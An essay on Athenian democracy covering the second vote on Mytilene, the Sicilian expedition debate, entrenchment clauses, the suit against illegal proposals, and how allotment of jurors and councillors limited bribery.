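The overnight delay probably did more to save Mytilene than the speeches did. There is little sign that the Assembly had new information at the second vote. Thucydides reports no new message from Paches, and Cleon and Diodotus had argued the same two sides the day before. Thucydides does describe a change of mood before the debate. If most citizens woke up wanting to reconsider, Cleon may even have won some of them back, because the vote was almost even.

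The second debate did bring out a distinction that the first decree had ignored, because Diodotus's motion separated the men whom Paches held responsible from the rest of the city. But Diodotus overstated some of his facts. He said that the common people had taken no part in the revolt and had surrendered the town of their own accord as soon as they had weapons. In fact they had refused orders and demanded food, and it was the government that came to terms. Historians also disagree about his claim that the common people in the allied cities were friendly to Athens. Harris cites G. E. M. de Ste Croix, who showed that democrats in many of these cities did support Athens, and Jacqueline de Romilly, who pointed to cases where the wish for freedom was stronger. On Mytilene itself, Harris thinks the narrative supports Diodotus, since it attributes the start of the revolt to only about a thousand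 men.

In 420 an earthquake gave the Athenians an extra day to consider an alliance with Argos, Sparta's rival. Alcibiades, a young politician who wanted the alliance, had tricked Spartan envoys into telling the Assembly that they lacked full powers to negotiate, although they had told the Council the opposite. He then denounced them, and the people were ready to ally with Argos at once. Thucydides reports that the earthquake struck before they could ratify anything, and the meeting adjourned. The next day the trick was still undiscovered, but Nicias, a general who favoured peace with Sparta, persuaded the Assembly to send an embassy to Sparta first. The embassy achieved little, and Athens made the alliance with Argos anyway.

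### Sicily, 415 BC

The Sicilian decision was also based on a deception. Egesta, a city in western Sicily, wanted Athenian help in a war with its neighbour Selinus. Its envoys brought sixty talents of silver, a month's pay for sixty ships. They and the Athenian envoys who had visited Egesta told the Assembly that the city had plenty more in its temples and treasury. Thucydides, in *The Peloponnesian War*, calls the report "as attractive as it was untrue". The Assembly voted to send sixty ships and gave the generals, Alcibiades, Nicias and Lamachus, full powers.

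Five days later the Assembly met again to decide how to equip the fleet. Nicias, who had not wanted the command, tried to reopen the question of whether to send it at all. He said that Athens had enemies close to home, that its peace with Sparta was a peace in name only, and that some of its subjects in the north had been in revolt for years. Even if the Athenians conquered Sicily, he argued, it was too far away and too populous to hold. He attacked Alcibiades, without naming him, as a man too young to command who hoped the war would pay for his racehorses. He also urged the older men to vote against the expedition even if they feared looking cowardly.

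Nicias ended by asking the presiding officer to put the question to the vote again. If the officer was afraid to, Nicias said, he should remember that breaking the law could not harm him with so many people behind him, and that he would be acting as the "physician" of a misguided city.

Most of the next speakers wanted to keep the decision. Alcibiades, who hoped that the command would bring him wealth and fame, said that the Sicilian cities were full of mixed crowds with no loyalty to their homes and would come over to Athens one by one. He added that the fleet could always bring the army back, and warned that a city that stopped expanding risked falling under the rule of others. After him the Egestaeans and some exiles from Leontini, another Sicilian city, begged for help, and the Athenians became keener on the expedition than before.

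Nicias then tried to frighten them with the cost. He said that the expedition would need an overwhelming fleet, a large army with archers and slingers, grain ships, bakers, and as much money as possible, because most of the money Egesta had promised did not exist. He expected this either to put the people off or to give him a safe force if he had to sail. But the people decided that he had given good advice and that such a large force would make the expedition safe. The older men thought that it could not come to serious harm, the younger ones longed to see foreign places, and the poor expected wages at once and a conquest that would pay for wages permanently. One citizen told Nicias to stop making excuses and name a figure. He reluctantly asked for at least 100 warships and 5,000 heavy infantry, and the Assembly gave the generals full powers to decide the numbers. About 135 ships sailed,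 and they found far less money in Sicily than Egesta had promised.

Thucydides records no new vote on whether to go. Nicias had asked the people to reconsider the expedition, but they ended up voting more resources for it. Once a crowd has accepted a goal, a warning that it will be difficult can easily lead them to commit more to it.

Opinion had also not turned against the decision between the two meetings, as it had over Mytilene. Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, says in his *Life of Nicias* that Alcibiades had won over the crowds with his promises before the Assembly met, and that young men in the training-schools and old men in the workshops sat together drawing maps of Sicily. More days of this were unlikely to help Nicias, who doubted the story about the money but had no witness to disprove it.

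Voting in the open made it harder for the Assembly to change its mind. According to Thucydides, the few who disliked the plan to invade Sicily kept quiet because they feared that raising a hand against it would look unpatriotic. An earlier vote probably adds to this pressure, since anyone who objects is then opposing the city's declared policy rather than just a proposal.

Second votes also give the losing side another chance, whether or not it deserves one. Nicias asked for a new vote because he had lost the first. If the Athenians had spared Mytilene on the first day, Cleon could also have asked for a second meeting. In 406, a repeated vote went against the generals on trial after Arginusae. No source records a limit on how often the Assembly could return to a question. If there was none, the side that won the last vote before officials acted would prevail.

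### Was a second vote legal?

Nicias's words to the presiding officer are hard to explain if second votes were an ordinary part of Assembly business. For a long time, scholars had found the verb for putting a matter to the vote again only in his speech in early Greek prose, so Thucydides might have invented it. Dover showed from an inscription that it was a recognised procedural term. The Athenians also had names for offences, so this does not settle whether second votes were lawful. But they must have come up often enough, or caused enough trouble, to need a name.

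The phrase about breaking the law is also hard to interpret, because its Greek verb means to loosen or undo. Dover compares a later passage in the Gospel of John, where the same verb means to break a law.

The events of 427 are good evidence against a general ban on second votes. The officials agreed to reopen the Mytilene decree without any recorded worry about the law. Cleon attacked the reopening on many grounds but never called it illegal. He came closest when he praised laws that never change, which has puzzled commentators because the decision on Mytilene was a decree, not a law. Harris suggests that Cleon may have meant the general rule that allies had no right to revolt and would suffer for it, as Naxos, Thasos, Euboea and Miletus had. On that reading, his remark was not about the legality of second votes.

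The meeting about Sicily may have been different because its agenda was equipping the fleet, so a vote on whether to sail could have gone beyond what the Council had prepared. The original decree might also have contained a penalty for trying to reverse it, though Thucydides mentions none. Most likely, second votes were lawful but risky for the presiding officer, who held his post by lot for a single day and could be prosecuted afterwards by an angry opponent. In 427 the risk was small because most citizens plainly wanted to vote again, but in 415 Nicias was asking the officer to take it for a minority. The safeguard was therefore easier to use after most citizens had changed their minds than when someone still needed to persuade them.

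### Clauses that forbade a second vote

The Athenians sometimes wrote into a decree or law a penalty for anyone who proposed to change it, a provision modern scholars call an entrenchment clause. The idea of binding the city in advance was old. Ancient writers say that the Athenians swore to keep the laws of Solon, their early sixth-century lawgiver, for ten years or, in another version, a hundred.

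A typical clause appears in the fifth-century decree that founded a colony at Brea, in Thrace. Any speaker who proposed undoing the decree, or any official who put such a proposal to the vote, would lose his civic rights and property unless the colonists themselves had asked for the change. In 431, at the start of the Peloponnesian War, the Athenians set aside 1,000 talents to be used only if an enemy fleet attacked the city, and made it a capital offence to propose spending the money on anything else. The founding decree of the naval alliance that Athens led from 377 threatened death or exile for anyone who tried to undo its terms.

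*Athenian Democracy and Legal Change* (Schwartzberg 2004) examines why people who valued change would restrict their own power to change the law in this way. The Athenians saw the power to alter their laws as fundamentally democratic, and Greeks widely regarded this readiness to innovate as an advantage Athens had over Sparta. The Athenians remained committed to legal change after the disasters of the late fifth century, a full revision of the laws, and the more complicated law-making procedure of the fourth. But their readiness to change also made Athens a difficult ally, since other cities could not be sure that the Assembly would keep a promise. Punishing anyone who tried to go back on a promise made the Assembly's promises more credible. Schwartzberg finds that entrenchment in the ancient world served a strategic purpose, whereas modern constitutions usually entrench rights. The reserve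 of 431 fits this account, as it protected the city's last line of defence rather than any citizen's freedom.

Harris gives more weight to the Greek respect for stable laws. He argues that Cleon's praise of unchanging laws expressed an ideal common to all the Greek city-states, rather than a specifically democratic or oligarchic one, and notes that the Spartan king Archidamus praised his people for obeying their laws. His view is compatible with Schwartzberg's account if the Athenians admired stable laws in general but insisted on their right to change any particular one.

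Entrenchment was not absolute, because the Assembly could remove a penalty it had created. In 412, after the defeat in Sicily, the powerful island of Chios revolted. The Athenians cancelled the penalty that protected the 1,000 talents and then voted to spend the money on ships. The clause had lasted nineteen years. It required the people to agree openly to set aside their own rule before they could vote to spend the money, so nobody could slip the spending into other business.

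An entrenchment clause could also protect a mistake, as did the decree that forbade anyone to repeat Archestratus's proposal to accept Sparta's peace terms. Those terms would have required the Athenians to pull down a section of the long walls that joined the city to its harbour. A few months later Athens surrendered and had to pull down the long walls entirely and give up all but a few of its ships.

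## How could a court overturn what the Assembly had approved?

A citizen could bring a suit against an illegal proposal even when he could not get a second vote, which required a willing officer and, in practice, a crowd that had already changed its mind. Once he swore to prosecute the proposer, nobody could carry out the proposal until a people's court had ruled on it. The earliest such suit that historians can date with confidence is from 415, the year of the vote on Sicily. The oligarchs abolished the suit in 411 and again in 404, and the restored democracy used it until 322.

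### From the oath to the verdict

The law that created the suit has not survived, so historians reconstruct the procedure mainly from court speeches. It began with a sworn challenge, which the accuser made during a debate in the Council or the Assembly. Giannadaki (2014), in *The Time Limit (Prothesmia) in the Graphe Paranomon*, shows that he could make it either after the Council had approved a draft but before the people voted, or after the people had passed the decree. No source mentions a challenge before the Council had approved a draft, when an accuser would have been taking a serious risk over a proposal that the councillors might reject anyway.

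Only a formal written motion exposed a man to the suit. Someone who gave his opinion in a speech was not exposed, and politicians were careful about the difference. In 349 Demosthenes told the Assembly that Athens already had the money it needed for the army, then imagined a listener asking whether he was formally proposing to transfer it. He answered that he certainly was not. Yunis (1988), in *Law, Politics, and the Graphe Paranomon in Fourth-Century Athens*, notes that a politician could also pay another man to be the named proposer of a motion.

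The accuser next lodged a written charge with the *thesmothetai*, six officials who served for a year and brought cases to court. At least 501 jurors heard the case. The accuser had a copy of the decree displayed next to a copy of the law that he said it broke, so that the jurors could compare the wording. After both sides had spoken, the jurors voted once, by secret ballot, on both the proposer and his proposal. If they convicted him, his decree was void. They could not amend or replace it.

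After a conviction, each side made a second speech proposing a penalty. The fines on record run from 25 drachmas to ten talents, which was 60,000 drachmas. A workman in the later fourth century earned perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 drachmas a day, so the smallest fine would have cost him about two weeks' pay and the largest more than he could earn in a lifetime. In theory the jurors could also impose death.

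If the jurors acquitted the proposer of a decree that the Assembly had already passed, the decree took effect. It is less clear what happened to a draft that the accuser had blocked before the people voted. Hansen thinks the acquittal enacted it, which would mean that a few hundred jurors could put into force a decree the Assembly had never approved. Giannadaki considers enactment by acquittal likely for a finished draft, because no speaker mentions sending one back to the Assembly, but this is an argument from silence. Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, describes the Assembly as enacting one such proposal after the trial.

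### What the proposer and the accuser risked

A man whom the courts convicted three times of making illegal proposals lost his civic rights, including the right to make proposals. The politician Demades lost his rights this way, but the Athenians restored them in 322 because they needed him to negotiate with the Macedonians.

A proposer was personally liable for only one year. The best evidence is a speech Demosthenes wrote in 352 for the prosecutor Euthycles. It recalls an Athenian decree of about 361 that discouraged Miltocythes, a rebel in Thrace who had hoped for Athenian help. As a result, his enemy King Cotys was able to seize a mountain and its treasure. The Athenians put one of their generals on trial over this, but by then the time limit for indicting the decree's proposer had passed.

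In *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*, Carawan doubts that any such time limit applied to decrees. The only text that states it outright is a late summary of another speech, and the summary's writer may have generalised from the rule for laws. Carawan thinks that the proposer of a decree remained liable, and that the real limit was practical, since no court could undo an order that officials had already carried out, such as an execution. But Giannadaki has the better case, because the passage about Miltocythes is hard to explain without a time limit, and Carawan mentions it only in a footnote.

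An accuser had a year to bring a charge, but the court could try it later. If the trial also had to take place within the year, proposers would have dragged out the proceedings until they were safe. Giannadaki suggests that the suit made up for a gap in the rules on accountability. An official had to submit his accounts after a year in office, but a man who only made proposals held no office and had none to submit.

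The accuser ran risks too. If he dropped the case or won less than a fifth of the votes (fewer than 101 on a jury of 501), he owed 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages. He also lost some of his right to prosecute, though historians disagree about how much. Hansen and others think he could no longer bring the same kind of suit. Harris argues that he could no longer bring any public prosecution, and the most direct evidence supports Harris, since the politician Apollodorus told a jury that if he lost his case he could never bring another public one.

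These penalties didn't stop men from prosecuting for profit. Athens had no public prosecutor, so the suit depended on volunteers, and some of them threatened politicians and rich men to make money. One frequent accuser, Aristogeiton, earned the nickname "watchdog of the democracy". Yunis regards such men as a necessary evil, because without them many bad decrees would have gone unchallenged.

### The parallel suit against an unsuitable law

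Once the Athenians had separated laws from decrees, they needed a way to challenge laws as well. The suit against an unsuitable law (*graphe nomon me epitedeion theinai*), whose first known case dates from 382/1, closely followed the older procedure. It had the same sworn challenge and suspension, a penalty set by the court and a one-year limit on the author's liability. An accuser could bring it before or after the lawmakers had approved the text.

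Proposers usually faced this charge for breaking the rules of law-making, and Canevaro sees something like constitutional argument in these cases. Athens had no separate written constitution, but the Athenians discussed new laws "as though there were a constitution", because they treated the existing laws as a coherent whole that any new law had to fit.

Historians know of only six suits of this kind. The speech against Timocrates comes from one of them. Another concerned Leptines, whose law had abolished most of the exemptions from costly public duties that the city had granted to its benefactors. Bathippus indicted him within the one-year limit but died before the trial. By the time others took up the case in 355/4, the year had passed, so the jurors could cancel the law but not punish Leptines.

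A court's power to cancel an old decree in this way is less certain. Apollodorus mentions two foreigners who lost their Athenian citizenship in court some time after the Assembly had granted it, but Carawan finds no clear case of a court cancelling a decree after its author had become immune.

### Aeschines against Ctesiphon

The suit historians know best was about a gold crown. In 337 Demosthenes' tribe elected him to the commission for repairing the city walls. He received ten talents of public money for the work and added 10,000 drachmas of his own. In 336, before he had submitted his accounts, Ctesiphon proposed that the city crown Demosthenes and have the honour announced in the theatre of Dionysus. In the proposal he praised both the gift and Demosthenes' constant service to the people in word and deed. The Council approved it, but Aeschines challenged it under oath before the Assembly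 could vote.

The case came to court in the summer of 330. For six years Demosthenes went without his crown and the Assembly could not vote on it, though no jury had found anything wrong with the proposal. Harris argues that it was the accuser who could delay a trial, and that Aeschines waited for a good moment. That moment seemed to come in 331, when Alexander of Macedon, Philip's son, crushed the Persian king at Gaugamela, because one of Aeschines' most serious charges was that Demosthenes had taken Persian gold. In a later article, Carawan suggested that the Council had forced Aeschines to act by reviving the proposal, but Harris finds no evidence for this.

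Earlier honours for Demosthenes, which Hyperides and Demomeles proposed in 338, were also delayed. A man named Diondas challenged them, and the case took about four years to reach a jury, which gave him less than a fifth of its votes. Sending an army could not wait as an honour could, so if a suit over such a proposal had taken even a few months, the oath alone would have defeated it.

At the trial Aeschines argued that Ctesiphon's proposal was illegal, untrue and against the city's interests. One law forbade the city to crown an official who had not yet passed his audit, and another, he said, forbade announcing such crowns in the theatre. He also attacked the proposal's praise of Demosthenes as false. To make this sound like a legal point, he claimed that all the laws banned false statements in public decrees, though he could not quote one that did. His main subject was Demosthenes' whole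 career, and the legal argument takes up only about 40 of the speech's 260 sections.

Demosthenes gave the law even less time, about 16 sections out of 324. He said the crown rewarded his gift, which was not subject to audit, rather than his conduct in office. He spent most of the speech defending his policy of resisting Philip, although it had ended in the defeat of Athens and its allies at Chaeronea in 338. The jurors acquitted Ctesiphon. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left Athens because he could not or would not pay the resulting fine.

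Many scholars have taken this verdict as proof that jurors could set the law aside when they liked a man's politics. H. J. Wolff, a German legal historian whose 1970 study shaped the modern debate, thought that Demosthenes had no legal case, and Yunis finds "more bluster than argument" in Demosthenes' reply. Harris disagrees, because Demosthenes cited several earlier decrees that had crowned men in the same position, and surviving inscriptions support Demosthenes' reading of the law. If Harris is right, the jurors may have believed that Ctesiphon had done nothing illegal.

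### Law, policy and the original purpose

Wolff held that the suit existed to protect the legal order. In his view, a decree was illegal if it conflicted with the laws, and speakers who brought in politics were abusing the procedure. Yunis replies that the political arguments were part of what the jurors had to judge. In the speech he wrote for Euthycles, Demosthenes announced that he would prove that a decree protecting Charidemus, a mercenary commander, was illegal, that it would harm the city, and that Charidemus did not deserve it. A surviving sentence by Lycurgus lists the same three points, and other prosecutors followed the pattern. Yunis concludes that a prosecutor had to argue both that the decree broke a law and that it was bad policy. Hansen thinks some prosecutors could do without the legal argument, but Yunis finds no case in which one did.

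A defendant could win acquittal even when his decree broke the law. After Chaeronea, when Athens expected an invasion, Hyperides persuaded the Assembly to pass a decree freeing slaves, recalling exiles and restoring lost rights. Aristogeiton prosecuted him and asked whether he had not read the laws that forbade this. Hyperides answered that Macedonian weapons had kept him from seeing the text, and the jurors acquitted him. Yunis says such open disregard for the law would hardly have succeeded in normal times.

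The jurors could also reverse a major decision. Apollodorus arranged his vote on the surplus money while Philip was attacking the northern city of Olynthus, and the Assembly chose the army over the festival fund. A relative of Apollodorus later claimed that the vote was unanimous. Stephanus prosecuted Apollodorus and won. The legal question was which fund the laws entitled to the money, but the verdict also affected whether Athens could pay for a war. We do not know how far the jurors took this into account, but they overturned a considered policy on an urgent matter rather than an obvious blunder.

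The original purpose of the suit is harder to establish. In the 1890s an American scholar, T. D. Goodell, used Athens to defend the US Supreme Court's power to strike down laws, which some European jurists considered an absurd power for a court to have. Historians went on comparing the Athenian suit with the Court's power for decades. In 1938 Ulrich Kahrstedt objected that the Athenians ranked laws above decrees only after 403, but the suit already existed in 415, so its original purpose could not have been to enforce that ranking.

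Wolff answered that the earliest prosecutors already appealed to the legal system as a whole. Carawan thinks this goes beyond the evidence, which is mainly the speech Xenophon gives to Euryptolemus, who tried to bring the suit in 406 but gave up under threats. In the fifth century, the Greek word for "illegal" could also describe someone who overstepped his proper role. Carawan therefore suggests that the suit began as a way to stop a person in power from wronging a particular victim, and became a way to control legislation only after the trial of the generals in 406. This is plausible, though Carawan admits that it involves some guessing about what people were thinking. The question matters less for the fourth century, when speakers plainly treated the suit as a defence of the laws.

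Josiah Ober rejects Hansen's view that the court was separate from the people. He argues that a jury and an Assembly were each a part of the citizen body that represented the whole. The *Constitution of the Athenians* fits Ober's view, since it says that the people run everything by means of decrees and courts. But juries worked under different rules from the Assembly, and jurors had to be at least thirty, which by Hansen's estimate excluded about a third of the citizens.

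### What politicians used it for

Hansen has collected 35 suits against illegal proposals from 403 to 322. Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren (2018), in *Making direct democracy work*, compare them with the 666 Assembly decrees from the same period whose subject historians know.

| Subject | Known decrees | Known suits |
|---|---|---|
| Honours and grants of citizenship | 362 | 18 |
| War and foreign policy | 192 | 4 |
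| Religion and festivals | 35 | 0 |
| Finance and public works | 17 | 5 |
| Other | 60 | 8 |

About half of the known suits, 18 out of 35, concerned honours. The two columns are not fully comparable, because about 70 per cent of the decrees survive on stone, while nearly all the suits are known from literary texts. Men whom the city had honoured also had good reason to get their decrees carved. Still, few of the known suits concerned war and foreign policy, where decisions could do the most damage. Hansen thinks the courts may have heard a suit against a decree about once a month, or some 800 over the whole period, but that is a guess from a small sample.

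Lyttkens and colleagues offer an explanation for the number of suits over honours. They assume that citizens often knew little about an issue and voted partly on the reputation of the politician behind it. They suggest that most voters cared little whether a particular man got a crown, so a trial about honours showed which of two rival politicians people preferred. Each year's jurors came from a single pool of 6,000, so a verdict sampled opinion in that pool.

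A jury of 501 drawn at random was quite an informative sample of the pool. If 51 per cent of the pool supported a politician, he would win 68 per cent of trials before such a jury. With 55 per cent he would win about 99 per cent, and with 40 per cent he would win roughly one in 900,000. After a few trials, he and a rival would both know who had more support. The stronger man could then threaten to prosecute the other's proposals at little risk to himself, and the weaker man would have to be careful about what he proposed. Lyttkens and colleagues think this made policy steadier, though they do not claim that anyone designed the suit for that purpose.

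The Ctesiphon case exposes a weakness in the model. If politicians could easily predict verdicts, it is hard to explain why Aeschines went to court in 330 and won less than a fifth of the votes. On the model's assumptions, an accuser with the support of only a quarter of the pool would fall below a fifth less than once in a hundred trials. Either Aeschines badly misjudged the jurors or the speeches changed many votes, and speeches have little effect in the model. Honours were also not always a neutral subject. Yunis points out that jurors' decisions on them counted as decisions on policy, and both speakers in 330 treated the crown as a verdict on the war with Macedon.

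Carugati, Calvert and Weingast (2023), in *Judicial Review by the People Themselves*, study two dangers that arose because Athens left the review of laws to ordinary citizens. Modern democracies usually leave it to expert judges, who can restrain a majority because they are not part of it. The first danger was partisanship, since a poor majority could use both the Assembly and the courts against the rich, who might then try to overthrow the democracy. The second was unpredictability. Lyttkens and colleagues, drawing on a 2016 paper on the same two dangers, explain that proposals in a direct democracy need not settle near the opinion of the middle voter, so a small shift in the majority can produce a large change in policy.

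Carugati and colleagues combine a formal model with historical evidence and conclude that Athens escaped both dangers because its institutions gave politicians the right incentives and its citizens broadly agreed on the value of constitutional democracy. They argue that both conditions were necessary.

An invented example shows how review can create such an incentive. Suppose the rich pay a tax of 5 per cent, the citizens at one meeting want 9, and the typical juror wants 6. If the Assembly votes for 9 and someone challenges the decree, the jurors can only approve it or go back to 5. They will choose 5, which is closer to what they want. A proposer who foresees this will ask for less than 7, because the typical juror would prefer 5 to anything higher. The court therefore moderates the proposal even if no trial takes place.

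If the jurors also wanted 9, however, review would change nothing. The second condition was therefore that jurors had to care about the survival of the system as well as their own share of the money. It is hard to measure how widely the Athenians shared this attitude. The obvious evidence is the long stability of the fourth century, but that stability is also what the theory has to explain.

### Were the jurors swayed by the same orators?

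The men who spoke in the Assembly also spoke in court, and the Athenians knew that a clever speaker could mislead a jury too. Yunis accepts this but argues that a popular politician had less of an advantage in court. The politician's opponent had a set time to speak and an audience that could not leave. The jurors had the text of the laws in front of them and voted in secret. Reconsidering a decree some time after the first debate could also weaken the effect of a speech. Proposers knew they might have to defend themselves before such a jury.

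Hansen adds that jurors were older than many of the citizens in the Assembly, that both sides had time to prepare, and that officials counted the votes. Courts also often spent a whole day on one case, far longer than the Assembly spent on most items.

The argument from age is the weakest of these. It rests on a general respect for older men's judgement, but in 415 Nicias found that older citizens could be as keen as young ones on a bad plan, the Sicilian expedition. The secret ballot is a stronger argument, because open voting had silenced some of the expedition's opponents. The equal hearing is also a stronger argument, because nothing guaranteed that anyone in the Assembly would oppose a popular motion at length.

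None of this protected jurors from a skilful misreading of the law. Under the proposal about Charidemus, anyone who killed him could be seized in the territory of Athens' allies. Euthycles, in a speech Demosthenes wrote for him, told the jurors that this would let the captors torture the accused or extort money from him without a trial. Harris shows that the word for seizure normally meant extradition, so the accused would have gone to Athens to face a court. Euthycles also claimed that the proposal was illegal because it applied to only one man, but the rule he quoted covered laws, and the proposal was a decree. No judge was there to correct either claim, so a juror who did not know better had only the defendant's speech to set against them.

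## What did choosing jurors and councillors by lot prevent?

Choosing jurors by lot protected the courts against a rich or powerful man picking, bribing or threatening the people who were about to judge him, though it could not help a juror who misunderstood the law. Choosing councillors by lot made it hard for anyone to keep control of the Assembly's business for long.

### The draw for the Council

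The Athenians shared out each tribe's fifty Council seats among its demes, which filled them by lot every year. Each tribe combined demes from the city, the coast and the interior. Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, compares the result to choosing French citizens by lot from a rich suburb of Paris, a cathedral town and a poor suburb, and making them live together for a tenth of a year to run the region. The outgoing Council examined the new members, and anyone it rejected could appeal to a court. Since nobody could serve more than twice, at least 250 new men had to join in an average year.

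The standing committee had a new chairman every day. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians* (also known in English as Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution*), no man could hold the post twice, so about seven councillors in ten must have had a turn in an ordinary year of 354 days. When the Council or the Assembly met, that day's chairman drew lots to choose nine other chairmen, one from each tribe not then on the committee, and to decide which of the nine would preside. This prevented anyone from bribing the presiding chairman in advance, since nobody knew who he would be.

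The standing committee was easier to approach, since its fifty members drew up the agenda for more than a month and everyone knew their names. The Council as a whole sat for a year, which gave people time to win favours from it. The Council used to choose the plans for public buildings and award the contract for the robe of Athena, but the Athenians came to think it was showing favouritism and gave both tasks to a jury drawn by lot.

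A draw could also be dishonest. The demes once drew lots for several offices besides Council seats, but they were found to be selling those offices. The Athenians moved those draws to the tribes, where a single deme had less control, but left the Council seats with the demes.

### A morning at the courts

Athens drew lots for jurors far more often than for councillors. Lanni (2026) explains in *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* that the yearly pool of 6,000 was probably drawn by lot from volunteers. The courts sat perhaps 175 to 225 days a year and, on Hansen's estimate, needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors each day. Members of the pool could choose whether to turn up.

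Each man in the pool had a ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme and one of the first ten letters of the Greek alphabet, which divided the jurors of his tribe into ten sections. The *Constitution of the Athenians* describes what happened on a court day in the late fourth century:

1. The jurors went to their tribe's entrance and dropped their tickets into ten chests, one for each letter.
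2. An official shook the chests and drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket came out hung up the others from his chest in a column. The Athenians chose him by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might have cheated.
3. The official then drew black and white dice. Each die decided the fate of a row of five tickets. A white die meant that all five men would serve, and a black one sent them home.
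4. Each man who had been successful drew a counter marked with the letter of a court. The official put his ticket in that court's chest, so that he could not go to a different one.
5. The juror received a staff in the colour painted over the door of his court. If he tried to enter another, the colour gave him away.
6. Once the courts were full, two officials drew lots to decide which magistrate would preside in which court.
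7. In each court the magistrate drew ten jurors' tickets, and from these ten he drew one man to run the water-clock and four to count the votes. The other five organised the jurors' pay.

For a long time scholars did not know what equipment the Athenians used for the third step. The Greek word *kleroterion* seemed to mean a room for drawing lots, but in the 1930s the American archaeologist Sterling Dow recognised it as the name of a machine. Several marble blocks survive with rows of narrow slots cut into the front and a channel for a tube down one side. Officials put the tickets in the slots and poured the dice into the tube, and the dice came out one at a time through an opening at the bottom. The surviving blocks date from around 164 BC. Demont thinks the machines of the early fourth century were probably wooden.

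### How the system grew

This routine replaced a much simpler one. In the fifth century a juror belonged to one court for a long period, probably the whole year, and the benches filled in order of arrival. A litigant who knew which magistrate would hear his case also knew roughly who would judge it.

Anytus, a politician who later helped to prosecute Socrates, reportedly took advantage of this. He had commanded a force that failed to save Pylos, an Athenian stronghold on the Spartan coast, and was tried for it in about 409 BC. He bribed the jury and was acquitted. The *Constitution of the Athenians* calls him the first to do so, but the claim appears in the less reliable historical half of the work, next to a complaint that Pericles had lowered the quality of juries by paying them. Anytus may only have been the first man widely believed to have bribed a jury.

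The Greek verb for bribing a jury is related to the word for ten. Eratosthenes, a scholar of the third century BC, explained the verb by saying that men who took bribes used to gather in tens near the courts, but he did not say why ten. One plausible guess is that each group contained a juror from each of ten sections, so that whichever section the officials sent to the briber's court, one member of the group would be on the jury and could collect the money. If so, the sections already existed by 409, and Anytus had found a way round an early version of the draw.

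Later steps are easier to follow, mainly through jokes in Aristophanes and other comic poets. Carawan (2015) uses this evidence to reconstruct them in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*. In Aristophanes' *Wasps* (422 BC), the jurors are a band of old army friends who walk to court together. By the late 390s, officials were drawing lots on each court day to assign the lettered sections of jurors to courts. In Carawan's reconstruction, jurors were still drawn for the pool once a year in local centres, where each man chosen received a token with his section's letter.

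Jurors then began to cheat. A comedy of 388 mentions men who had got "many letters", meaning several tokens, to improve their chance of sitting on any given day, or on a case where someone was paying. By about 370 the Athenians had moved the machines to the Agora, the central square, where jurors had to appear with the others from their part of the tribe. Even a man with spare tokens then had to enter the draw in his proper section. Later still, the Athenians drew a court for each juror separately, which broke up the sections.

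Carawan's dates are reasonable, but much of the detail depends on a few lines from comedies. It is clearer that people could at first know from the start of the year who would judge a case, and later could know only on the morning of the trial.

The Athenians also made jury bribery a crime, perhaps soon after 409. Fourth-century speakers say that the penalty was death, both for the man who paid and for the man who took the money. Isocrates, a writer of political pamphlets, nevertheless complained that the Athenians elected the most open offenders as generals. *Life Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* therefore overstates the case when it says that large juries and random assignment "precluded bribery or corruption". The legal scholar Kellam Conover, in an abstract that appears in Legal History Blog's *Conover on Political Corruption as Viewed from (Classical) Athens* (2012), thinks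 that nobody can measure how well the city's reforms against bribery worked, but that corruption seems to have become less disruptive over time.

### The rules inside the court

The lot decided who sat on the jury, and other rules limited how anyone could influence the jurors once they were seated. All the jurors had sworn to judge by the laws and decrees, or by their own sense of justice where no law applied. In the trial over his crown, Demosthenes reminded the jury that the oath also required them to listen to both sides equally.

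The water-clock gave both sides more time in larger cases. In a private suit over more than 5,000 drachmas, each litigant had ten measures of water for his first speech and three for his second. For a claim under 1,000 drachmas, he had five and two. A clay clock found in the Agora holds two such measures and runs dry in about six minutes, so the longest of these speeches lasted about half an hour. The juror in charge stopped the flow while the clerk read out a law or a witness's statement. In the most serious public cases, the clock ran without a break and the two sides got equal shares of a whole day. These limits kept a litigant from gaining an advantage by talking longer than his opponent, though a more skilled speaker still had one.

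The jurors voted without discussion as soon as the speeches ended, although they shouted at speakers during the trial. Cammack argues that this was deliberation as the Athenians understood it, since the Greek verb usually translated as "deliberate" meant thinking a question over in one's own mind rather than talking about it. Without discussion, a juror who had spotted a false claim could not warn the others, but a bribed juror controlled only his own vote.

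The jurors' vote became properly secret only in the fourth century. Boegehold (1963), in *Toward a Study of Athenian Voting Procedure*, describes the older method, in which each juror dropped a single pebble into either the prosecutor's urn or the defendant's. Bystanders could easily see which urn he went to. The Athenians fitted some kind of cover, perhaps a wicker funnel over both mouths, but the clink of the pebble may still have revealed his choice.

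Under the new method each juror received two bronze discs, one with a short hollow peg through the middle, which counted for the prosecutor, and one with a solid peg, which counted for the defendant. If he held a disc with his thumb and finger over the ends of the peg, nobody could tell which it was. He dropped the one he meant to count into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. Officials handed out the discs in front of both litigants, so that nobody got two of a kind, and the slot in the bronze urn took only one disc at a time. At a vote in one deme with looser controls, thirty men cast more than sixty ballots. A juror also received the token for his three obols of pay only when he voted, so nobody could take the money and abstain.

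Secrecy protected jurors from threats as well as bribes. Boegehold points out that the Thirty got the verdicts they wanted by making people vote in the open. Jurors also faced less violent pressure. Lanni collects passages in which speakers warned them that spectators, fellow citizens and even the women of their families would hold them to account for the verdict. With the new ballots, a juror could tell any of these people that he had voted as they wished.

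### How much harder did the draw make bribery?

A rough calculation shows what the morning draw achieved. Suppose that 30 per cent of jurors already favour a litigant but he does not know which ones. He has to offer bribes at random, and three in ten of them go to men who would have voted for him anyway. To bring his support up to half, he must bribe two-sevenths of the jurors:

0.30 + 0.70 × 2/7 = 0.50

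A man who wants to bribe two-sevenths of a 501-man jury has to bribe about 143 men if he knows in advance who will serve. If officials draw the jury from a pool of 6,000 on the morning of the trial, he has to bribe two-sevenths of the whole pool, or about 1,710 men, to expect the same share.

| Share already in his favour | Bribes needed in a known panel of 501 | Bribes needed in a pool of 6,000 |
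|---|---|---|
| 30% | 143 | 1,710 |
| 40% | 84 | 1,000 |
| 49% | 10 | 118 |

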